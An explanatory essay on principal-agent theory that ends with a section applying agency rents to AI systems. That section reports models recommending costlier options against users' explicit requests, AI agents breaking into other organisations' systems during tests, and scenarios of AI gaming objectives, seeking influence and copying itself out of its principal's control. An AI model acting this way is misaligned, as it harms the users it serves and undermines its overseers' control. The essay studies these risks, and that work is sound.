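Among these methods, only bribery requires the agent to be earning a rent already. If the baker bought nothing from high-cost millers, a low-cost miller would earn no rent and have nothing to protect with a bribe. A manager can make himself indispensable while earning no more than he could elsewhere, provided he controls the company's money. An executive needs only some influence over the directors, and an army needs only its weapons. But a rent that an agent gains through one of the other methods can later fund bribes or give him a reason to offer them.

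The baker would be better off if more millers had low costs, even though she would have to pay more rent. But an agent's greater ability can harm the principal when it also increases what he can gain by working against her, and she can neither limit what he does nor charge him for that gain in advance. The large army was worse for the ruler because it was better at carrying out coups. If its officers could have paid her 38 for their posts, she would have been better off with the large army, but they would have had to trust her not to take the money and dismiss them.

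The same thing can happen in the company example. If the present manager were no better than his replacement, he would have no bargaining power and no reason to overinvest. The company would invest about 90 million, and the shareholders would keep about 90 million. With the abler manager, who invests 256 million, the shareholders keep only 56 million, including the value of his own shares. If the board could hold him to an investment of 100 million, the shareholders would keep 95 million and be better off than with the replacement.

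## Can a principal end up worse off than with no agent?

The ruler with a large army and the shareholders with a more capable manager did worse than they would have with a weaker agent. A principal who does worse than with no agent is harder to explain, because a principal can usually refuse to hire anyone.

A principal can suffer an agency loss and still be better off than with no agent. The orchard owner with the penniless grower expects to keep 60, which is 10 less than in the first best. With no grower, she would get nothing if the fruit went unpicked.

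The principal suffers an absolute loss if she ends up with less than she would have had without the agent, and a relative loss if she gets a smaller share of a larger total. Suppose new methods raise the orchard's surplus from 70 to 200, and the grower's part of it rises from 10 to 100. The owner's share falls from 86 percent to half, but she now keeps 100 instead of 60. Her smaller share matters to her only if she and the grower compete for something in fixed supply. If both want the only house by the river, he may now outbid her, and she would then suffer an absolute loss in housing even though she has more money.

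An expected loss also differs from bad luck. Suppose the owner has to spend 20 on fertiliser before the season starts. One year in five the crop fails and she is 20 worse off than if she had hired nobody, but hiring is still a good decision because she gains 40 on average.

If the principal would have had nothing without the agent, she expects an absolute loss when his rent exceeds the joint surplus:

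$$R > W.$$

Either the arrangement destroys value, so that $W$ is negative, or the agent gains more than the whole surplus.

### Why a rational principal shouldn't expect to lose

Before making an offer, the principal can work out how the agent would respond to each possible contract and what she would get on average. She can also offer no contract. If she picks the best of these options, she can't expect less than she would get by refusing. This holds however selfish the agent is, however much he knows that she doesn't, and however large his rent. The argument has four premises:

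- She knows what the agent might do and how likely it is.
- If she refuses, she is left where she would have been without him.
- A court enforces the contract, and she can end it.
- Other principals' choices don't depend on hers.

A principal doesn't need complete knowledge to avoid ending up worse off than with no agent. The baker didn't know her miller's cost, but she knew the two possible costs and their odds, which was enough to protect her. She would have been at risk only if the miller could do something she had never thought of.

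### Actions the principal hasn't thought of

Suppose a new spray makes the fruit look perfect on the day a court would inspect it, but ruins it within a week and poisons the soil. The spray costs the grower 2 to use. If the grower uses it, the owner has no crop to sell and has to spend 50 on the soil. She has never heard of the spray, so she offers the usual 25 for a good crop.

| Grower's choice | Grower's expected pay | His cost | His expected gain | Owner's result before pay | Owner's result after pay |
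|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes care | 20 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 60 |
| Neglects the trees | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Uses the spray | 25 | 2 | 23 | −50 | −75 |

He uses the spray. The owner ends up at −75, so her agency loss is 145. The joint surplus is −52 instead of 70, so 122 of her loss is efficiency loss. The other 23, less than a sixth of the total, is his rent.

If she had known about the spray, she would have offered him nothing, let him neglect the trees, and kept 40. A smaller bonus wouldn't have worked, because the spray always pays him better than care, and it pays him better than neglect at any bonus above 3.33.

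She would also have been protected if she had merely suspected that such a spray existed. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the grower knows of one. A bonus of 25 then gives her $60 - 135\pi$ on average, while paying nothing gives her 40, so she should offer the bonus only if $\pi$ is below about 15 percent. If her estimate of $\pi$ is right, her expected payoff is never below 40, although she can still end up with less if she offers the bonus and he uses the spray. But if she believes that $\pi$ is 5 percent when it is really 50, she offers the bonus expecting 53 and gets −7.5 on average.

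Zhao (2010), in *Unawareness and Contracts*, distinguishes uncertainty from unawareness. Someone who is uncertain knows that there is something they don't know, but someone who is unaware of a possibility doesn't know even that, so they can't assign it a probability or mention it in a contract. The owner can't forbid a spray she has never heard of. If a court could check what the grower had used, she could permit only listed products, but that would also rule out harmless products she hadn't heard of.

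Economists have written much less about unawareness than about uncertainty. In *Moral Hazard With Unawareness*, Zhao (2008) lets either party be unaware of actions, so either may be surprised after signing. The principal may also be wrong about what the agent is aware of, and can use the contract to inform him. Zhao finds that awareness isn't always valuable, and the orchard suggests one way this could happen. If the owner knows about the spray and knows the grower doesn't, she can safely offer him 25, which gives him a rent of 10. If she knows he has heard of it, she offers nothing and he loses the rent.

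In other models of unawareness, the agent is the one who overlooks something. Von Thadden and Zhao (2012), in *Incentives for Unaware Agents*, study workers who follow a habit because it hasn't occurred to them that they could do otherwise. Paying them for results makes them think about the alternatives, so an employer may do better not to. In the example of the grower who dislikes risk, suppose that most such growers look after the trees out of habit. They will do so for a flat payment of 11, which leaves the owner 69, compared with 68 under the contract that rewards a good crop. A grower who realises that he could neglect the trees will take the 11 and neglect them, which leaves her only 29. The flat payment is better for her than the contract that rewards a good crop if more than 97.5 percent of growers are unaware.

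The few aware growers then earn a rent that they wouldn't get if everybody were aware. Von Thadden and Zhao likewise find that in their model, aware agents earn large rents when unawareness is widespread. The employer still expects to gain from hiring, because she knows how many agents of each kind there are. Whether a principal ends up worse off than with no agent therefore depends on who is unaware.

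Zhao's thesis includes a model in which an unaware party can end up worse off than with its outside option. An employee who doesn't know that the employer can choose a poor pension plan accepts a job, assuming without thinking about it that the plan will be normal. The employee believes the participation constraint is met, but it isn't. The employer is fully aware, and Zhao assumes that hiring never leaves the employer worse off than not hiring. The owner facing the unknown spray is in the same position as the employee.

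These models explain what happens once someone has overlooked something, but not how often people overlook things or how much harm results. The loss of 75, for example, follows from the assumption that the spray exists and does 50 of damage.

### Contracts that limit the damage

A principal who knows she may have overlooked something can look for a contract that still works tolerably well. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) considers a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but has no idea what else he might do. She judges each contract by its worst possible result.

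Suppose the owner gives the grower a third of the crop's value. The grower can always take care, which gives him $80/3 - 10$, or about 16.7, so he will choose an unknown action only if it gives him at least as much. His pay must then average at least 16.7. The owner keeps two thirds of the crop, which is twice his pay, so she is sure of at least 33.3 on average, whatever the unknown action is.

Contracts that work best when everything is known can be much more fragile. In the orchard with three possible results, the owner minimised the rent by paying 50 for an excellent crop and nothing otherwise. Suppose an ordinary crop is worth 90 and an excellent one 120. She then expects to keep 66 if the grower takes care. But he gains only 5 from taking care, so he would prefer an unknown method that cost him nothing and produced an excellent crop slightly more than one time in ten, and no crop otherwise.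 That method would leave her about 7, whereas giving him a third of the crop's value would guarantee her 34.

Carroll proves that no contract with a fixed payment rule gives a better guarantee than the best linear one. All the principal knows for certain is the least the agent can gain. To turn this into a minimum for herself, she needs a link between his pay and her profit, and Carroll shows that any contract's guarantee comes from a straight-line relationship of this kind. Replacing the contract with the line itself leaves the guarantee at least as good. If the known action produces $E[y]$ on average and costs the agent $c$, his best share is $\sqrt{c/E[y]}$ and her guarantee is

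$$\left(\sqrt{E[y]} - \sqrt{c}\right)^2.$$

For care in the two-result orchard, this gives a share of about 35 percent and a guarantee of 33.4. Paying nothing would guarantee the principal more, because neglected trees yield 40 on average at no cost to the grower, and Carroll assumes that an agent who is indifferent between actions chooses the one the principal prefers. If neglected trees never bore fruit, the 35 percent share would be her best choice.

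The guarantee doesn't improve if the agent might have only one unknown action instead of thousands, or if the principal offers him several contracts to choose from. But Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) have shown that drawing the agent's share at random can raise the guarantee, in some cases by an arbitrarily large amount. Carroll had noticed that no single set of unknown actions is the worst for every contract, and left random contracts for later work.

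If the grower had money, the owner could be sure of getting 70 by selling him the season's crop in advance, as long as the grower also paid for any damage to the orchard.

The original bonus of 25 is a quarter of a crop worth 100, but it didn't guarantee the owner 30, as the same reasoning would suggest, because the court judged the fruit by its appearance rather than its value. A share protects the principal only if she can measure what she cares about. If the owner had paid the grower a quarter of the money from selling the fruit, the spray would have earned him nothing.

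The owner also needs a limit on how bad output can get. Carroll sets the worst possible output at zero but notes that this is only a choice of starting point, so the guarantee is measured from the worst output. If the grower could do up to 50 of damage, paying him a third of everything above that level would guarantee the owner about 17. If he could do 200 of damage, the same share would guarantee her only −33, which is worse than hiring nobody. She could still pay him nothing, since in Carroll's model the agent gains nothing from the damage itself. Carroll warns that the model doesn't suit agents who might gain a great deal from harmful actions, such as stealing all the output.

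### When rivals also hire agents

A principal can end up worse off with an agent than without one, even if she foresees everything and the agent does exactly as he is told. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analyses owners who hire managers partly to influence their competitors.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs 3 a unit to make. If they sell $Q$ units in total, the price is $15 - Q$. If the owners choose their own quantities to maximise profit, each sells 4 units at a price of 7 and earns a profit of 16.

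Each owner would like her rival to believe that she will sell more than this, because the rival would then cut back. But an owner who cares only about profit has no reason to carry out the threat, and her rival knows it. She can make it believable by hiring a manager and paying him according to

$$\alpha \times \text{profit} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{sales revenue}.$$

The smaller $\alpha$ is, the less weight the manager gives to production costs. If only one owner hires a manager, she does best with $\alpha = 0$, which makes him ignore those costs completely. He sells 6 units, the rival cuts sales to 3, and her profit rises to 18. If both owners hire managers, each owner chooses $\alpha = 0.2$. Each manager then acts as if a unit cost 0.6 to make and sells 4.8 units, and the price falls to 5.4.

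| Who hires a manager | First owner's profit | Second owner's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 16 |
| Only the first | 18 | 9 |
| Both | 11.52 | 11.52 |

Each owner would have earned 4.48 more if neither had hired a manager. But if one owner dismissed her manager while her rival's stayed on under the same contract, her profit would fall from 11.52 to 10.24, so each was right to hire given that the other did.

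Fershtman and Judd assume that each firm has many managers to choose from, so managers earn only what they could get elsewhere and their rent is zero. (The profits above leave out managers' pay, which would make the owners' loss larger.) The managers hide nothing and don't shirk, so the owners' loss isn't an agency loss. Customers gain more from the lower price than the owners lose, so the total surplus is 69.12 instead of 64.

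The result depends on how the firms compete. Fershtman and Judd find that if firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, owners pay managers to keep sales low. A high price from one firm encourages the other to raise its own, so delegation helps the owners at their customers' expense. In both cases, a rival has to know how the manager is paid, because a secret incentive can't influence the rival's decisions. Fanti, Gori and Sodini show in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game* that the owners' dilemma can also disappear if managers bargain over their contracts.

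Chopin, in *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, estimated how managers' actual pay responded to sales and profits and failed to confirm the theory's predictions. Managers of most firms earned more when profits rose. The example is therefore better evidence that delegation can hurt rational principals than that delegation has often hurt shareholders.

Principals can also compete for the same agent, which economists call common agency. In *Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994), interest groups offer a government campaign contributions in return for protection from foreign competition. The government is their agent, and it weighs the contributions against the welfare of voters.

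Suppose a government that cares only about contributions can give a subsidy of 10 to one of two industries. Each would pay up to 10 for it, so the winner pays 10 and gains nothing. Now suppose a tax on the losing industry funds the subsidy. Winning is then worth 20 to each industry, because it receives 10 instead of paying 10. If competition drives the winning contribution up to 20, both industries end up at −10 and the government collects 20. An industry that stopped bidding would still have to pay the tax.

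Dixit, Grossman and Helpman reach a similar result in a general model of taxes and transfers, where competition between lobbies becomes a prisoners' dilemma and the government captures all the available gain. The government earns this gain because the lobbies can't agree to stop competing. It isn't an agency rent, because the model has complete information. Grossman and Helpman also discuss why lobbies may sometimes prefer help through trade policy. One possible reason is that a government can extract less from lobbies when it has only inefficient ways of moving money between industries.

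### When the principal can't go back

If the owner can dismiss the grower, she loses 75 to the spray only once, because she then knows about it and won't offer the same contract again. If she has hired him for five seasons on the same terms and can't end the contract, she may lose 375. The right to dismiss an agent therefore limits the loss from unawareness, provided the first surprise doesn't take everything.

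An owner who knows in advance that she won't be able to dismiss the grower, or who doubts that a court will enforce the contract, can refuse to hire him. A rational principal therefore faces an expected loss from weak courts or an entrenched agent only when she fails to foresee the problem or can no longer turn the agent down without harm.

Hiring an agent can leave a principal worse off by reducing what she could earn without him. Suppose an owner can look after her own trees and make 30 a season. She hires a grower, keeps 60 in the first season, and sells her tools. From the second season on, she could make only 5 a season without him. If nobody else knows the trees and he has all the bargaining power, he can leave her with only that 5. After two seasons she has 65, slightly more than the 60 she would have made alone. After three she has 70 instead of 90, and she falls further behind each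 season.

In each later season she is right to keep him, because dismissing him wouldn't bring back the 30. Her mistake was selling the tools, or failing to set his pay for the whole period in the first contract. From the third season on, his gains come mostly from being the only person who can do the job, so they are closer to a monopoly rent than to an agency rent.

A principal can also end up worse off if the agent can harm her for turning him away. A watchman who has learned where a warehouse's keys are kept might threaten to steal goods worth 30 unless the owner keeps him on. If he asks for 20 and nobody can stop him, she should pay to avoid the larger loss, but she is 20 worse off than if he had never worked there. A gang that sells protection can make the same kind of threat without having worked there. Models that hold the principal's outside option fixed leave this case out.

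### Losses and the size of the rent

The grower with the spray gained 23, but a principal can lose almost as much as the owner did in that case even when the agent gains very little. Suppose the spray costs the grower 14 instead of 2, and he has enough money to pay an entrance fee of 10 for the job, which should take away his whole rent. Before the fee, he would get 10 from taking care and 11 from spraying, so he sprays and keeps a rent of 1 after the fee. The owner receives 10, pays out 25 and loses 50, which leaves her at −65.

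| Case | Principal's payoff without agents | With agents | Agent's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap spray, no fee | 0 | −75 | 23 |
| Costly spray, entrance fee | 0 | −65 | 1 |
| Rival firms with managers | 16 | 11.52 | 0 |

The grower compares only his own gains, so a difference of 1 in his payoff can determine whether the owner makes 70 or loses 65. An absolute loss can therefore occur whether the agent's rent is large, small or zero. To judge the danger, the owner would need to know what the grower could do to the orchard and whether she could stop him, and she can't infer either from his rent.

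## What do agency rents tell us about delegating to AI systems?

In 2019, an AI researcher and an economist began a debate about whether the modest rents in economists' models are a reason to worry less about advanced AI. The difference between an agent's rent and the harm the agent can do is central to that debate.

### Do smarter agents earn larger rents?

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control of AI systems without a sudden takeover by a single machine. In the first, machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob decide whether he should. As such systems take over more of the economy, companies increase their measured profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints while creating a false sense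 of security. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence and game whatever standard people use to judge them. These systems might behave well for years and then fail together.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this was a prediction about agency problems. For it to come true, AI systems' rents and their principals' losses would have to grow so fast as the systems became more capable that people ended up worse off than before. He knew of no agency research that supported it.

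Hanson thought it more plausible that rents and losses grow in proportion to the work. This happens in the orchard example if every amount doubles. With a crop worth 200 and care that costs 20, the grower's rent rises from 10 to 20 and the owner keeps 120 instead of 60. But this grower can still only care for the orchard or neglect it. A more capable grower might also discover something like the spray that ruined the soil, and the owner couldn't estimate that loss by scaling up the old figures.

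Hanson also noted that economists usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest rents, and that they haven't found smarter agents to be more of a problem. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because models in which every agent is perfectly rational contain no comparison between more and less clever agents. Christiano pointed out in the comments on Hanson's post that the principal is perfectly rational in these models too. He suggested treating greater intelligence as better information, which he thought most researchers in the field would do. Hanson answered that only some kinds of information cause agency problems, such as what an agent knows about his own ability or effort, and that smarter agents needn't have much more information of that kind.

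The baker's problem shows what follows if Christiano is right about this. Suppose an ordinary miller can bear a loss and learns his cost only after signing, while a cleverer one works it out beforehand. The baker keeps 25 on average with the ordinary miller and 20 with the cleverer one. So a better-informed agent can be worse for the principal, but the baker is still far better off than with no miller. The disaster Hanson asked about could follow only if one of the premises that protect a rational principal failed.

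Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers and doubted that the child would do worse with cleverer ones. Christiano replied that the child does worse when the king next door gets cleverer advisers, because competition then forces both rulers to hand over decisions they no longer understand. Hanson wanted a model in which two competitors both lose because the agents they can hire have become more capable. In Fershtman and Judd's model, rival firms both lose by hiring managers, but the losses come from how the managers are paid rather than how clever they are, so the model only partly meets his request.

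### What if nobody can enforce the contract?

Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, answered Hanson's example with real child rulers. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, Richard III. In Ayutthaya, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after a reign of 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find modest rents because they study places where institutions punish agents who go too far, and that nobody can count on institutions to restrain a very powerful AI system.

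Hanson replied that lawyers, sociologists and political scientists also use agency theory, and that a few betrayals don't show that smarter agents are worse on average. Another participant pointed out that advisers have also deposed plenty of adult rulers. Unless they deposed child rulers more often, the historical examples show that delegating power is dangerous, but not that a gap in ability between ruler and adviser makes it more dangerous.

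Armstrong's argument shows that results from models with a court don't carry over to a world without one, but not that courts and regulators will fail, a question he said needed separate study.

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the debate after consulting several economists. They suggested that people would soon stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce agreements with them. Stopping would limit the damage if the first failures were visible and small, but it wouldn't help a principal who had already sold the tools she needed to do the work herself, or one who lost everything in the first failure.

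### Small rents and later influence

Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario didn't need unusually large rents. They concluded that the scenario was compatible with agency theory, because economists work out how much an agent gains but not what he does with the gain. An employee who buys a gun with his wages and shoots his employer has harmed her badly, but the gun isn't part of his rent.

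Suppose an AI system earned the grower's rent of 10 a season and saved all of it, while the owner saved 3 of her 60. If both earned the same return, the system would end up with 77 percent of their combined savings, even though the owner gets six-sevenths of the surplus every season. She would be richer than without the system but would have lost most of the influence that wealth brings. Whether that harms her depends on what she and the system compete for.

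Hanson had already mentioned that AI systems might save and eventually own most capital, but he called this a well-known concern and said it wasn't Christiano's. Christiano thought the two outcomes didn't differ much. They disagreed partly about whether to call a shrinking share of influence an agency failure. By the definitions used here it isn't one, since the share can shrink while the owner's agency loss stays at 10.

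Carlier and Davidson also warned that agency models are brittle, meaning that a small change in assumptions can completely change the best contract. In the orchard example, changing a single probability was enough to remove the grower's rent. A general answer to how large AI rents will be is therefore unlikely.

Hanson protested that people can criticise any theory for its assumptions. He also denied having claimed that the research was strong evidence against high rents, saying he had claimed only that those who think AI is a special case should have to argue for it. That is a reasonable starting point, but a model whose principal overlooks nothing can't be evidence against the worry that people will overlook something an AI system can do.

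The economists whom Carlier and Davidson consulted didn't expect much from models of unawareness either, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson pointed out that the same is true of supply and demand models. Both sides have a point, since a principal can learn of a danger from a model like the spray example, but not how likely it is.

### Does an accident mean a very large rent?

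Carlier and Davidson treated the "accident" scenarios of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky differently from other dangers. In these scenarios, a system does its assigned task in a way its designers never foresaw, with catastrophic results. Carlier and Davidson wrote that this implies very high agency rents, and that rents are a good measure of the harm because the failure happens while the agent is doing its job.

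This confuses the agent's gain with the principal's loss. Hanson wrote in his original post that a difficult agency relationship can give the principal less of what she wants even if the agent earns no more. The grower with the spray likewise did enormous damage for a small rent.

Carlier and Davidson use an example from Stuart Russell in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine develops a catalyst that works very fast but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Suppose its objective gives this method a score of 100 and a harmless method 99. The machine gains one point by choosing the catalyst, but there is no common unit for comparing that point with the lives lost. Most of the victims never delegated anything to the machine, so their losses aren't part of the principal's agency loss. The scenario implies an immense loss but doesn't determine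 the size of the rent.

### When the agent is the company

The term "AI agent" leaves unclear whose interests are involved. A business that pays for a model's answers is also delegating to the company that supplies the model. That company wants money, so economists can calculate its rent in the usual way.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a supplier who could secretly answer with a cheaper model than the customer expects. The customer sees only the answer. She can check its length for free, and can then pay 30 cents for a person to compare it with a reference model's answer. In the calculations, an answer that wins the comparison is worth $2 to her, and the supplier chooses between three older OpenAI models. The calculations use public prices as an estimate of the supplier's costs.

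Her best contract pays 3 cents for a long answer. If the answer is short, she has it checked and pays 47 cents if it wins. The published probabilities, which are rounded, give these approximate results per answer:

| Model the supplier uses | Expected payment (cents) | Supplier's cost (cents) | Supplier's gain (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5 | 0.03 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.5 | 0.03 | 4.5 |
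| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 0.47 | 4.6 |

The supplier does slightly better with GPT-4o, the model the customer wants. He earns a rent of about 4.6 cents because he could have collected nearly as much for a cheap answer, just as the careless grower could collect a bonus in a good year. Saig and colleagues call this an information rent. Here it counts as a limited-liability rent, because the supplier hides an action and the customer can't fine him for a poor answer.

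The rent is almost ten times what a GPT-4o answer costs to produce, but it is small compared with what the answer is worth. An answer is worth $1.08 to the customer on average, and she keeps about $1.00 of that. Her agency loss is roughly 8 cents, made up of the rent and 3.3 cents for checking.

Checking can create a rent as well as reduce one. In this example, GPT-4o is worth paying for only if the customer can check answers, so the option of checking creates a rent for the supplier. The same thing happened when an inspector made it worthwhile for the orchard owner to pay for care. In a second set of calculations, the customer always wants the best of six models to fix software bugs, and she pays according to how many tests the repairs pass. A larger set of follow-up tests then generally lowers the supplier's rent, which approaches zero as the tests become more informative.

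Saig and colleagues calculate these hypothetical contracts from benchmark data, assuming that the customer can dictate terms and knows how often each model succeeds. In practice, most customers pay a posted price per unit of text, which gives a supplier no direct reward for using the better model. The supplier's real costs are probably below the public prices, in which case the true rent would be slightly higher.

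### What could the system itself keep?

It isn't obvious that an AI system acting as the agent can earn a rent, because it would need something that counts as a gain and an outside option to compare it with.

*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) models a client who delegates to a wealth manager, who in turn delegates to an AI system that carries out whatever specification it receives. In the model, the system has no utility of its own, can't decline the work, and doesn't choose how hard to try, so all the rents go to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that incentive schemes can't align an artificial agent as they might align a manager, but it still expects other agency costs. A system told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them unresolved, and giving it more freedom to act reduces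 the supervision it needs but lets more go wrong.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues for a fuller use of the theory. Even someone who could observe everything inside a language model might not be able to predict what it would do, so information can still be hidden when the agent is a program. This is a good reason to expect agency losses, but the system earns a rent only if it also gains something from what it hides.

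An AI system's rent would most likely take the form of computing power. Carlier and Davidson suggested that economists could replace the wage in their models with computing time that the system uses for its own purposes. Suppose a job needs 60 hours of processor time and a system claims to need 80. The extra 20 hours are a rent if the system spends them on a goal of its own, and an efficiency loss if it wastes them on clumsy code. The principal is billed for 80 hours either way, and would have to know what the system was trying to achieve to tell the two apart.

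An AI system that loses everything when its task ends can't build up rents. The company that owns it may also take whatever it earns, so even a very productive system could end up with nothing. Hanson compared this to slavery, where slave owners took most of what slaves earned above subsistence.

The rent also depends on the system's outside option. If the alternative to working is being switched off, and we count that as zero, all 20 diverted hours are rent. Now suppose the system could copy itself to someone else's computers and get 15 hours there. Its rent from staying falls to 5, although its principal is in more danger than before, so a falling rent could be a bad sign. If it could get 25 hours there, it would do better to leave.

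Competition may not remove these rents, even though AI systems are easy to copy. Rival suppliers with different costs could undercut one another, but hidden effort can preserve a rent however many rivals there are, as in the answer to Wei Dai's question about competing growers. Copies of one system might also know the same things, which would let the principal check their reports against each other, as the baker could with two mills on one river. That works only if the copies don't coordinate, and Hanson lists easier coordination among agents among the things that make agency problems harder.

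Much of this assumes that people pay an AI system or bargain with it, but developers mostly decide what a system pursues by training it. Perfect training would leave no conflict of aims and therefore no rent, but under imperfect training the principal can suffer simply because she left something out of the objective.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a principal who cares about several features of the world but gives the agent an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the agent can improve the features in the objective by taking resources from the others.

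Suppose the orchard owner has 100 hours of automated work to divide between fruit and soil. With $x$ hours on fruit and $y$ on soil, her value is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. The split is now 20 hours on fruit and 80 on soil, for a value of 13.4. She tells the system to grow as much fruit as possible. As it moves hours from soil to fruit, her value first rises, reaching 14.1 when the split is even. If she checked the results then, she would think the objective was good. But the system keeps going until all 100 hours are on fruit, and her value falls to 10.

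Her loss is limited here because the soil matters to her only up to a point. If her value were $\ln x + \ln y$, it would fall without limit as the hours spent on the soil approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective for long enough makes the principal's utility arbitrarily low. They also show that the principal can do better by updating the objective over time, or by letting it refer to the whole state of the world. In the example, she could stop the system at the even split and tell it to look after the soil.

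This is close to the first of Christiano's two scenarios. No rent has to be involved, because the system needn't want the fruit or hide anything. The result depends on the principal failing to step in while her value is falling, so it is most worrying where damage is slow to appear or hard to reverse.

### Machines that make more machines

AI systems might also divert resources to their own kind without intending to. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine lasts one period and copies its software onto the machines it makes. People decide how much electricity each machine gets but can't rewrite its software.

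The software consists of a single number, $h$. A machine uses its first $h$ units of output to make copies of itself and turns the rest into consumer goods. The efficient machine has $h = 1$, so it replaces itself and makes goods with everything else. If its total output is 1.5, consumers get 0.5. If a copying error produces a machine with the same output but $h = 1.5$, that machine makes one and a half copies of itself and no consumer goods.

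If buyers can read the software, the market can keep this faulty machine from spreading. Nobody pays for its copies, so a firm that owns one gives it too little electricity to multiply. Ely and Szentes show that the efficient economy can then be stable. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the faulty one gets as much electricity as the others and spreads. If one machine in a thousand were faulty at first, the faulty machines would match the efficient ones in number after about 17 generations at that rate. The only stable outcome is then an economy in which machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing.

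The most surprising result concerns buyers who can see almost everything. Suppose they observe how many copies a machine made, give or take an error of at most $a$. An efficient machine never appears to have made more than $1 + a$ copies, so buyers can reject all the copies of any machine that does. If $G$ is the distribution of the error, a machine with software $h$ still multiplies each generation by at least

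$$h\,G(1 + a - h).$$

This product equals 1 for the efficient machine. If $h$ is slightly higher, the machine makes slightly more copies, but its chance of being detected rises much more slowly, because errors close to the maximum are rare. The product is then greater than 1, so the faulty machine spreads. Ely and Szentes conclude that any imperfection in monitoring, however small, makes the efficient economy unstable.

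Better monitoring still slows the spread of faulty machines. Suppose the monitoring error can be as large as 10 percent in either direction, with a density that falls in a straight line from its peak at zero error to zero at the limits. A machine that makes 1 percent too many copies is caught once in 200 times, so its numbers grow by about half a percent per generation and double in roughly 140 generations. If the largest possible error is 1 percent, the fastest-growing faulty machine needs about 14,000 generations to double its numbers.

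The conclusion also depends on large errors being rare. If every error between −10 and 10 percent were equally likely, a machine that made 1 percent too many copies would be detectable one time in twenty. It would then die out if buyers rejected all the copies it made on those occasions. Ely and Szentes rule this case out by assuming the density of errors is continuous. The model also leaves out the simplest remedy, erasing a machine's software and reinstalling a version that people trust.

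The faulty machines have no wages, preferences or outside options, so what they gain isn't an agency rent. But the cause is similar, since the machines spread only because people can't tell they are faulty. This gives some support to the second part of Christiano's argument, in which patterns that expand their own influence come to dominate, but the model can't show whether training real systems produces such patterns.

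### How AI agents behave in experiments

*Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) was an early test of whether language models follow their principal's aims. Agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, overrode those aims in a simple online shopping task. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more when the researchers changed who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training.

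In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, asking 13 models to recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from a fixed list of 200 options. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who made the same requests but differed in five ways, including whether they were rich or in financial trouble. In some trials the model could look up the user's profile or read the user's email, and in others it knew nothing about the user.

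Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to richer users. With full access to the profile, Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 and $122. The models could work out a user's wealth from emails that had nothing to do with the trip. Hiding the financial part of the profile removed most of the gap, but hiding the user's employment didn't, and it raised Claude Opus 4.8's insurance gap to $317.

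These gaps aren't necessarily losses, because a rich traveller who says only that she has a meeting in Chicago may well prefer a better seat. Asking for the cheapest flight is a more telling test. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, a difference of $208. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the difference was only about $20. Each figure is an average over a list of five recommendations, so even a model that followed the request perfectly would average somewhat more than the cheapest fare of $91. Setting a maximum price brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

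In the usual agency problem, the agent knows something that the principal doesn't. Here the user gave the agent her private information, and the agent used it against her instructions. But the experiment didn't pay the model for recommending expensive flights, and if she bought one, the extra money would go to the airline. A human travel agent on commission would earn a rent by making the same recommendations, while the model's behaviour looks like an agency loss without a rent.

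The results are mixed on whether more capable systems make worse agents. Within the GPT-5 family, the flight gap grew from $13 for the smallest model to $107 for the largest. But GPT-5.5 had a smaller gap than GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.8, which had the largest gap overall, largely followed an instruction to find the cheapest flight. Priyanshu and colleagues tested single requests from invented users, so real users who can object to a first suggestion might fare better.

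In summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents in OpenAI's case seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. The break-ins did harm, but the agents earned a rent only if they valued a better score or something else they obtained, and we can't tell from the break-ins alone whether they did.
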